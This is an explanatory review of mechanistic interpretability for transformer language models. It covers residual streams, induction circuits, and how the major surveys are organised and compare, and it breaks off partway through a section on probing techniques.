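# Surveys of mechanistic interpretability for transformer language models: what they cover and where researchers disagree

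## What a transformer computes and what reverse-engineering it means

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal representations and computations to explain its behaviour. Engineers choose how to train a language model, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody decides in advance what any one of them should do. A developer can therefore know that a model gives the right answer without knowing how it computes that answer. Most of the field now works on the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers still dispute what makes a study "mechanistic", but nearly all of them describe the transformer the same way and use the same few terms for what they hope to find inside it.

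### One sentence on its way through the model

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". A competent model completes the surname.

Before the model receives the text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The program splits less common words into several tokens. Here the eleven tokens are "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", "was", "thin", "and", "bold", the full stop, "Mr" and "D". The model then assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of being the twelfth token.

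Each vocabulary entry has a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The lookup turns the text into eleven vectors, one for each position. GPT-2-style models also add to each one a vector that encodes its position.

A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Every layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in layer l as two additions:

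h′(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(h(l−1))

h(l) = h′(l) + MLP(h′(l))

Layer l computes h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output, where the MLP's input already includes the attention output. The running vector h at each position is the residual stream. An activation is any vector that a part of the network produces while processing an input, so h(l) and the two outputs are all activations.

The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and these are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score for that pair. In a decoder-only transformer, the kind that generates text, j never exceeds i, so later text cannot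 influence earlier positions. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted sum of the values, and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix:

a(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d_head ]

output(i) = W_O × Σ a(i, j) v(j)

Here d_head is the length of the short vectors, often 64 or 128. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the formula separates into two independent parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws from, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over from them.

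An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to d numbers, the size of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and there are typically 4d of them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector paired with a fixed vector. The better the input fits the pattern, the more of that vector the neuron adds to the stream.

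After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the output matrix, also called the unembedding. This gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts well, "urs" gets one of the highest probabilities.

The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block. It is linear except for a scale factor that depends on the input, and analysts usually fold it into the neighbouring matrices. Newer models also change the attention and MLP blocks themselves. In Llama 3, heads in the same group share keys and values, and the MLPs are gated. DeepSeek-V3 replaces its MLPs with a mixture of experts.

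### Why addition turns the model into a graph

The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs, because each component adds to the stream rather than overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the components exchange information only by adding vectors to it ("writing") and multiplying it by matrices ("reading").

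A head in layer 20 can thus use the output of a head in layer 3, even if layers 4 to 19 neither used nor changed it. The vector that the early head adds stays in the residual stream unless a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. The late head only needs a matrix that responds to that vector's direction. Multiplying the early head's output matrix by the late head's input matrix gives what they call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the late head reads from the early one. Two heads may also not interact at all, since each uses only a few directions in a very large space.

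The output matrix is linear too, so every logit is a sum with one term per component. Ferrando and colleagues expand a toy model of two layers, with one simplified head in each, and obtain four paths from input to output: one that bypasses both heads, one through the first head, one through the second, and one through both in turn. A real model has vastly more paths, but the same principle applies. Its components form the nodes of a graph, with an edge between two components where the later one reads the earlier one's output. A component's term in the sum is only its direct contribution. A head may add almost nothing to the logit of "urs" and still matter a great deal because another head depends on it.

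The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give the same model. Researchers who want to know what the stream contains therefore usually look for directions in it rather than single coordinates. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, however, which gives some reason to expect that a single neuron might represent something.

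### Features, circuits and universality

The terms for what one might find in such a graph predate the work on language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and proposed three claims that they called speculative: networks contain features, connections between features form circuits, and similar features and circuits arise in different networks. The surveys of language models still treat all three as objects of study.

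A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations. Rai and colleagues give "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as possible features of the token "dog". Olah and colleagues treated features as directions in activation space. Many later papers make the same assumption, but some dispute it. Their best-studied example was a family of neurons that respond to curved lines, each at a different angle. Their tests included rotating images, which made one neuron stop responding as the next began. They also set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original neurons.

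A circuit is a part of the network's graph that carries out a particular behaviour. In InceptionV1, the nodes were neurons or directions and the edges were the weights between them. One circuit detects a car by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In transformers, researchers also accept whole attention heads or MLP layers as nodes, so two papers can both report circuits but describe them at very different levels of detail.

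Universality is the extent to which the same features and circuits appear in different models or tasks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks and called this evidence of universality anecdotal. Universality matters because most detailed circuit analyses concern small models. Without it, as Rai and colleagues note, researchers would have to analyze each new model and task from scratch.

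Single neurons turned out to be awkward units for reverse-engineering. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and image tests showed no sign of a property that the three share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

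Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation after following the car-detecting neuron into the next layer, where the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition, meaning that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. The pressure towards superposition seems even greater in transformers. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one.

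Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. If it were true, we would expect to find polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

### The induction circuit

A model can continue "Mr D" with "urs" by searching the text for an earlier "D" and repeating what came after it. Elhage and colleagues found a pair of heads that does this in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The later head is called the induction head, and the two heads form the induction circuit, the most familiar example of a circuit in the field.

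The first member is a previous-token head in an early layer. At each position it puts most of its attention weight on the position just before and copies the identity of that token into the residual stream. Afterwards the stream at each position holds the token itself and a record of its predecessor:

| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | D | Mr |
| 3 | urs | D |
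| 4 | ley | urs |
| 11 | D | Mr |

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 11 encodes the current token, "D", and its keys come from the records in the right-hand column. The query therefore matches the key at position 3, where the record is "D", but not the key at position 2, where the token itself is "D". The head puts most of its attention weight on position 3, so it copies the token there and raises the logit of "urs". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head enters the keys of another.

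A model with a single attention layer cannot do this in general, because it has no earlier head to leave the record. Elhage and colleagues showed that its heads amount to tables of three-token patterns, in which one earlier token and the present one adjust the odds of the next. As a side effect, a head that raises the odds of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the odds of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The induction circuit does not need a table, because its rule is the same for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving the two-layer model random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

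*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses that test to define an induction head. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the definition describes only behaviour, it is easy to apply to models whose weights are too complicated to read. However, a head can meet the definition without anyone having traced the earlier head whose output it relies on.

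### Evidence that information is present and evidence that the model uses it

Suppose a neuron is strongly active whenever the text contains the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. This correlation shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, especially since a vector can remain in the residual stream's sum although no later component reads it. Researchers get causal evidence by intervening on the neuron. If they raise or suppress its activation and the output moves towards or away from blue things, the neuron plays a part in the computation. A common intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They also warn that showing an intervention changes a behaviour supports a much weaker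 claim than fully identifying the mechanism.

Research on induction heads shows how much the two sorts of evidence can differ. Olsson and colleagues tested whether these heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. This is a correlation, and some other change in that period could have caused both. When they modified the architecture to change when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed too, which is harder to explain by a separate cause. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the in-context learning. They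 had no comparable ablations for large models and rated their evidence there as medium and correlational.

Later studies added evidence from interventions. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ablates the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in large, widely used models, and concludes that these heads are essential for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured a broader ability, so the result supports their hypothesis but doesn't settle it.

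*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with very high induction scores in all eight small open models it studied, between 0.87 and 0.98 compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Ablating the top head had a clear effect on a copying task in three of the models (opt-125m, pythia-160m and pythia-410m), but the effect was weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family. The GPT-2 models may still rely on induction heads, since a model with several may well copy successfully after losing one. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage as removing the head, or more. In pythia-70m the loss was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head. These results show that a near-perfect induction score is a poor guide to how much a given head matters, and that an explanation based on attention alone is incomplete. Elhage and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that they had made little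 progress on MLPs, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### The comparison with decompiling

Researchers often explain their aim by comparing neural networks to software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which a computer can execute but people can't read, and the architecture to the machine that runs it. The task is then to recover something like the source code.

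Researchers can reverse-engineer very small models almost literally. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a trained transformer into a programming language whose operations mirror attention and MLPs. They then delete as much of the program as they can while its predictions still match the model's on at least 90% of inputs. One four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which they cut to three. The method also automatically recovered the induction algorithm from a model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens. In this algorithm, one step stores the previous token at each position, and another retrieves the token whose stored predecessor equals the current token.

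Reverse-engineering a transformer differs from decompiling ordinary software in at least one respect. Ordinary software began as readable code written by a person, whereas training goes straight from an objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between, as Olah observes in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. A short program may therefore not exist. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of their eleven algorithmic tasks, they obtained models that handled the longer inputs, and those models could be decompiled. The models for the other three tasks could not. On a set of simple formal languages, the method succeeded for nine of the 14 languages on which models generalised to longer inputs and for none of the three on which they did not. The method may be responsible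 for some failures, because it needs layer normalisation to behave almost linearly, but Huang and colleagues think that many models that fail on longer inputs contain no short program. They consider it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, given how varied its training data are. They find it more plausible that it contains short sub-programs for particular tasks, as the presence of induction heads suggests.

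## The main surveys, how each is organised, and which to use for what

Researchers have published their findings on such sub-programs in conference papers, company reports and forum posts, and at least seven long surveys try to organise this work. The surveys explain many of the same methods and cite many of the same papers. They differ mainly in how they sort the material, what they leave out and when they were finished.

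### The early surveys and the order by technique

Tilman Räuker and colleagues published *Toward Transparent AI* in 2022, before most of the work on circuits in language models. It covers methods for interpreting the internals of all kinds of deep neural networks, and sorts the methods by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. Later authors treat it as the general reference. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) refers readers to it for a fuller account of methods that look inside a network.

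Bereska and Gavves, Ferrando and colleagues, and Rai and colleagues all produced surveys in 2024, at about the same time. Bereska and Gavves start with definitions and six numbered hypotheses, such as the claim that features are directions in activation space. They then place eleven kinds of method on four scales:

- whether the method intervenes on the network or only observes it
- whether researchers use it during training or afterwards
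- whether it explains one component or the whole network
- whether the explanation is partial or comprehensive

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another to measure its effect. It counts as an intervention that gives a local and partial explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Bereska and Gavves class it as observational and comprehensive, although "comprehensive" describes the method's aim better than its results. The scales make it easy to see how methods can be combined. For example, researchers can use an SAE to propose features and then patch activations to test whether a feature has any effect.

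Safety is the other subject of their survey. They hope that interpretability will help people detect deceptive models, anticipate new capabilities and provide concrete evidence for warnings about risk. They also warn that it might speed up the development of dangerous systems, since research on induction heads has already inspired changes to model architectures, and that people who overestimate its methods might trust a model too much. They expect it to help more with dangers inside a single model than with broader ones, such as harmful changes to the economy. They describe almost every benefit in the chapter as one that interpretability "could" or "may" bring, which fairly reflects the evidence in 2024.

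Ferrando and colleagues wrote a shorter technical introduction to the decoder-only transformer, using one notation for all its components and the methods used to study them. They group the methods by purpose: some locate the input tokens or model components responsible for a prediction, while others decode the information in an activation. They then catalogue known mechanisms and provide a guide to software tools. They give little space to applications or future research.

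A survey ordered by technique suits a reader who knows a method's name and wants to learn how it works and which variants exist. It is less helpful to a reader with a question about a model. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a model recognises French could use a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations), a sparse autoencoder, an intervention, or the logit lens (which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation to see which tokens it makes most likely). The engineer would have to read about all four before choosing one.

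### Rai and colleagues' order by task

Rai and colleagues address this problem by starting from the research question. Their revised survey has a "beginner's roadmap" with three branches, one for each of the objects that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020:

- Feature study
  - Targeted: does this activation, or this set of neurons, encode a particular feature?
  - Open-ended: what are all the features that this activation encodes?
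- Circuit study
  - Of a behaviour: which components produce it, and how?
  - Of a component: what does this attention head or MLP layer do in general?
- Universality study
  - Of features: do the same ones appear in other models or tasks?
  - Of circuits: do other models produce the behaviour in the same way, and do the components keep their roles?

Each task has a workflow and a choice of techniques for every step. The engineer with the question about French would look under targeted feature study and find probing. A colleague with no particular feature in mind would look under open-ended study, where the usual tools are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and displays of the text that activates each neuron.

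The research tasks overlap, since studying a behaviour includes interpreting the components involved. But an account of a component must hold across different tasks, so researchers usually have to study several behaviours before they can say what one attention head does. Universality studies repeat the feature and circuit workflows on other models or tasks and compare the results.

Rai and colleagues presented the first version of the survey, also from 2024, as a review of objects, techniques, evaluation and findings, without this emphasis. Its roadmap already included both kinds of feature study and both kinds of circuit study, so the task order predates the revision. The revision added the universality branch, worked case studies and a section on how mechanistic interpretability differs from other interpretability research. In the survey's circuit workflow, which had begun with locating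 the components, researchers now first choose a behaviour that the model performs reliably and decide what will count as a node in the graph.

In the first version, human ratings of a feature's interpretability could serve as a measure of its faithfulness, meaning how well the claimed feature matches what the model does. These are different properties, since a description can be clear and still be wrong about the model. The revision corrects this by evaluating them separately. It measures faithfulness through proxies such as a probe's accuracy on new examples, or by changing the feature's value and observing the output.

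Organising by task also has drawbacks. Information on sparse autoencoders is spread across the chapters on techniques, workflows, case studies and findings. Some research fits none of the three branches. Work on how mechanisms form during training appears only among the findings, and applications, such as editing a model's knowledge, take up about two pages.

### Orders built on open problems, uses and safety

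*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is about what researchers cannot yet do. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the review for Schmidt Sciences in January 2025. It combines the views of nearly thirty researchers, any of whom may disagree with parts of it. The problems fall into three groups: methods and their foundations, applications, and the field's relations with society, including how technical results might inform policy.

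Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding of a network's decision-making by a practical standard, which is whether knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They divide reverse-engineering into decomposing the network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions, and discuss the problems with each step. This structure is useful for choosing a research project, but it may discourage beginners because the survey first mentions many methods when discussing their failures.

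*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) is organised around practical use. It describes six families of methods for locating the components behind a behaviour and three for steering, which means changing those components or their activations to alter the output. It then covers eight areas of application, including safety, multilingual ability, reasoning and more efficient training. For each method, it gives a formula, the parts of the model it applies to and its scope. It also tags more than 200 papers by the locating and steering methods they use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues have promised to keep the survey up to date.

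They criticise earlier theoretical surveys, among which they count Ferrando and colleagues', for treating the field as an observational science. They criticise applied surveys, including those of Rai and colleagues and of Bereska and Gavves, for describing applications too generally and blurring the difference between diagnosing a model and changing it. The complaint about applications is fair, because their own chapter on the subject runs to more than ten pages. The complaint about blurring seems less fair to Bereska and Gavves, who have separate sections on observation and intervention. However, Bereska and Gavves mostly use "intervention" to mean a temporary change that tests a hypothesis, while an engineer who steers a model wants the change to last.

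In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. This question is a harder test than asking how interpretability might help, because an internal method has to add something that ordinary testing doesn't. The survey is more than 180 pages long and starts with the limits of behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs. Whole chapters cover how mechanisms develop during training and how to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Barez and colleagues also propose a framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, compare six research orientations and supply code notebooks that reproduce key findings. Their section on risks covers false confidence, failures after deployment, misuse and the neglect of other safety work.

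### The same circuit paper in each survey

A well-known study shows what these orders mean in practice. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 Small chooses the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Since the correct name, Mary, is the indirect object, researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as important for the task.

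The revised survey by Rai and colleagues places Wang's study under circuit study of a behaviour and uses it as the worked example, so a reader can follow it in one place from the choice of task to the final evaluation. The first version listed the result among behaviours with known circuits, covered the methods under ablation and path patching, and put the tests under evaluation. Its closing discussion mentioned the study again because Wang had chosen the task for being simple and algorithmic. Critics call this "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys only where there is light.

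Bereska and Gavves cite the paper under circuits, under activation patching, and under the heading "Large Models – Narrow Behavior". GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, but it is large compared with the toy models that researchers train on a single mathematical task and try to explain completely. Readers can see from the heading that the circuit explains only a narrow part of what the model does, which they could not learn from a list of techniques.

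To find the work by Wang and colleagues in the survey by Ferrando and colleagues, the natural places to look are the methods for attributing a prediction to components and the catalogue of known mechanisms. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the obvious place is circuit discovery, the last of the six families of locating methods. The chapters on applications are less promising, since Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a behaviour rather than improve the model.

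Sharkey and colleagues cite the IOI paper first as an example of research on circuits, and later to support the view that a whole layer is too coarse a unit for taking a network apart. Their section on turning circuit discovery into a standard procedure covers the problems with this kind of study. Barez and colleagues mention the IOI circuit in their history of the field, but their recurring case study is the induction head, which appears in the chapters on features, circuits and training.

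A survey's order matters to a reader who has a question but doesn't know that the relevant paper exists. Rai and colleagues' order helps this reader find the study, and Sharkey and colleagues' order helps them find the objections. A reader who knows the paper's title can find it in any of these surveys with a text search.

### What makes a study "mechanistic"

The surveys also differ in what they count as mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings of the term in use. The narrow technical meaning covers research that uses causal methods to find mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations. The broad technical meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals, causal or not. The narrow cultural meaning covers all research from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural meaning covers all research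 on interpreting AI, especially language models.

They trace the confusion to the history of the term. Olah coined it in 2020, while he and his colleagues were studying image classifiers. Most interpretability research on images then used saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an output, and Olah wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from them. The distinction made less sense for language, because researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been examining neurons, attention patterns and internal representations since about 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018. When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, it entered a field that already had similar goals and methods.

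Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, often because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. NLP researchers began to complain publicly that this community was rediscovering old results. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the workshop, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper did not engage with about five years of relevant work.

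Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence that the newer community rediscovers earlier work consists partly of social media posts, and both had published in the older tradition. Still, some of their examples are easy to check. Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in a model, although two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. NLP researchers had also been experimenting with sparse encodings since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe do credit the work on induction heads with a real advance, because it explained how a pair of attention heads interact, while earlier studies had described heads individually. They also note that the newer community more often confirms its findings about attention by intervening on the model. The charge of rediscovery is therefore stronger for probing and sparse encodings than for circuits.

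The choice of definition determines which studies belong in a survey:

- A probe that shows a network encodes grammatical categories is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense, unless an intervention shows that the network uses them.
- A dictionary of sparse autoencoder features has the same status, however central it is to the community's work.
- A benchmark that compares only inputs and outputs fails both technical definitions.
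- The ablations of induction heads meet the narrow definition. They fail a stricter one that some causality researchers propose, which demands a complete causal path from input to output. The induction account leaves out how the model recognises that a pattern is repeating.

Rai and colleagues adopt the broad technical definition, so probing clearly belongs in their survey. They also urge the community to make more use of related work from outside it. The narrow definition would keep almost all of the circuit branch of their roadmap but exclude much of the feature branch, because probes, the logit lens and autoencoders provide only correlations without an intervention.

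The two versions of Rai and colleagues' survey show how much the boundary of the field can move. In the first, they wrote that Ferrando and colleagues' survey did not particularly focus on mechanistic interpretability. In the revision, which came after Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper, they list it as focused on mechanistic interpretability. Yet Ferrando and colleagues begin their methods with input attribution, which estimates how much each input token contributed to a prediction. This is the text counterpart of the saliency methods from which Olah had wanted to distance his work.

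The other surveys set the field's boundaries differently. Bereska and Gavves define it by its ambition to reverse-engineer networks comprehensively and by its motivation, AI safety, so a study's purpose counts as well as its method. Sharkey and colleagues include research on how a model solves a general class of problems but exclude research on why it made one particular decision. A probe can therefore qualify if the information it finds carries over to many inputs. Barez and colleagues take the most inclusive view of the field's history, counting 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton as part of it.

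The boundary affects anyone searching the literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular tutorials often begin their reviews of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who starts there will miss most of the earlier debate about probes, including findings that some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. The same problem can affect newer methods for reading activations.

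### Starting from components or from concepts

Several surveys try to settle the boundary of mechanistic interpretability by distinguishing bottom-up from top-down research. Bottom-up researchers break a model into small components, work out what each one does and put the pieces together. Top-down researchers start with a behaviour or a human concept, such as honesty, and look for what corresponds to it inside the model.

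Bereska and Gavves call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up and treat concept-based interpretability as a separate approach. But they include probes among the core methods of mechanistic interpretability, and admit that the line between mechanistic and concept-based probing is not clear-cut. Sharkey and colleagues put both approaches inside the field. They describe reverse-engineering as working out what a given component does, and concept-based work as looking for the components that play a role chosen in advance. Rai and colleagues divide feature studies in much the same way, into open-ended ones that start from an activation and targeted ones that start from a concept. Circuit studies mix the two approaches, since researchers first choose a behaviour and then take apart the components that produce it.

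The main argument for working bottom-up is that a model may not use human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers in modular arithmetic, where counting wraps around as on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the transformer used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only after taking the network apart, and they probably could not have found the method by searching the network for familiar concepts.

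Working bottom-up, however, requires a suitable unit, and none of the obvious ones is satisfactory. Attention heads can be polysemantic, just like neurons, and some representations may span more than one layer. Starting from a concept at least gives the researcher something definite to test, but a slightly wrong concept can lead to a wrong conclusion. Bereska and Gavves describe a model trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers first needed a non-linear probe to read out which squares held black or white pieces. Nanda later found that a linear probe was enough when it looked for "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", which was how the model represented the board.

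The definitions of a feature reflect the same disagreement. Rai and colleagues, like Ferrando and colleagues, define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input. Bereska and Gavves define it as a unit of representation that cannot be divided into simpler independent factors, whether or not people can name it. If networks rely on patterns that nobody can name, a list of features could be complete by the first definition and still miss part of what the network does. The second definition avoids this problem but gives researchers no easy way to recognise a feature.

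### Which survey for which reader

| Survey | Date | Scope | Order | Most useful for | Thin or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | 2022 | Deep neural networks of all kinds | Part of the network explained | Older methods and work outside language | Most circuit research on language models |
| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024, later revised | Mechanistic interpretability and safety | Concepts, then techniques | Definitions, hypotheses, possible benefits and harms | Step-by-step research workflows |
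| Ferrando and colleagues | 2024 | Decoder-only language models | Techniques, grouped by purpose | Mathematics and notation | Applications, future research |
| Rai and colleagues | 2024, later revised | Transformer language models | Research task | Planning a first study | Steering, training dynamics |
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025 | Mechanistic interpretability in general | Open problem | Weak points and research topics | A gentle introduction |
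| Zhang and colleagues | January 2026, later revised | Large language models | Locating, steering, application | Choosing a method to change a model | A separate chapter on validating explanations |
| Barez and colleagues | November 2026 | Mechanistic interpretability and safety | Methods, then safety uses | Recent evidence and evaluation | Brevity |

A survey's date matters most for what it says about sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves wrote that theory supported the idea that these networks can recover a model's true features, but acknowledged that the quality of the results was hard to measure. Rai and colleagues called autoencoders the dominant approach to open-ended feature study and described the research as promising but still early. Saphra and Wiegreffe were already more sceptical in October 2024, pointing out that autoencoders inherit many of the old objections to probes,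 including the lack of causal evidence.

By January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues had written a section arguing that current ways of decomposing networks lack solid theoretical foundations. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues discussed a series of failures, such as dictionary items that never become active, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The 2024 surveys are still good explanations of how an autoencoder works, but their judgements of how well the method performs are out of date.

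A newcomer should start with the revised survey by Rai and colleagues, consult Ferrando and colleagues' paper for the mathematics as needed, and then try some of the notebooks that accompany Barez and colleagues' paper. The first version of the Rai survey is shorter but lacks the case studies that make the workflows easy to follow.

Zhang and colleagues offer the most direct route from a problem to a method for an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour. They organise their survey on the assumption that locating a component is the natural first step towards improving the model. The engineer still has to check that the chosen component is the right place to intervene and that the change does no damage elsewhere. Barez and colleagues' chapters on causal verification and evaluation can help with these checks.

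A safety researcher should read Barez and colleagues first, because they compare internal methods with behavioural testing and have the most recent evidence. Bereska and Gavves remain useful because they record what people hoped interpretability would do for safety, so readers can compare later results with those hopes.

Critics will find the most technical objections in Sharkey and colleagues, and the most on the field's history and habits in Saphra and Wiegreffe. Barez and colleagues colour their citations to distinguish formally published work from research without peer review, which helps with a literature that began largely on blogs. Some of these surveys share authors, so their agreement is not entirely independent evidence. Mor Geva and Stella Biderman contributed to both Sharkey and colleagues' review and Barez and colleagues' survey, and the latter also includes Saphra and Ziyu Yao,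 one of Rai's co-authors.

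## Testing whether an activation contains a given piece of information

Researchers can test whether an activation contains a piece of information, such as whether the input text is French, by training a classifier on activations, converting the activation into scores over the vocabulary, or having a language model describe it in words. All three methods can give a positive result even when the model never uses the information, and the more powerful ones can do so even when the activation doesn't contain it.

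### Probing

To build a probe for French, the engineer runs the model on passages in French and other languages, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token position, and labels it "French" or "not French". Most of the examples go into training a classifier and the rest serve as a test. The usual classifier is linear:

P(French) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, training determines w and b, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on the test passages, a single direction w in activation space separates French from other text.

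A probe can score well because of flaws in its data. If the French passages all come from news reports and the English ones from novels, the probe may learn to detect news instead of French, and test passages from the same sources won't reveal the mistake. Accuracy is also misleading when one label is rare. If 5% of the text is French, a probe that always answers "not French" is right 95% of the time. It is better to report precision, the share of "French" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of French text that the probe identifies.

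Sparse probing restricts the probe to a few neurons in order to locate a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for about 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features required a combination of polysemantic neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. In middle layers, they found single neurons that responded to broad contexts such as French text.

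Suppose a neuron is active on 20% of French tokens and almost no others. Its high precision and low recall suggest that it represents something narrower than French, perhaps French function words, and that other neurons cover the rest. Low precision with high recall would suggest that the neuron represents something broader, such as Romance languages, or that it is polysemantic.

A probe can also succeed because of its own capacity to learn. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict the labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels is much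 better evidence that the activations contain part-of-speech information than one that scores 97% and 93%.

More complex probes tend to be more accurate, but their success is harder to interpret. If an activation encodes two numbers, for example, a nonlinear probe might learn to compute their product even if the model never does. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov therefore proposed measuring how easily a probe can extract a property, based on both the probe's accuracy and its complexity. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to use simple probes where possible and compare them with probes trained on random representations. They also warn that low accuracy does not show that a property is absent, because the probe may be too simple to find it.

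Even a selective linear probe shows only that the information is available. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the information and measures the effect on the model's output. For a yes/no property with probe direction w, it replaces h with

h̃ = h − [(h · w) / ‖w‖²] w

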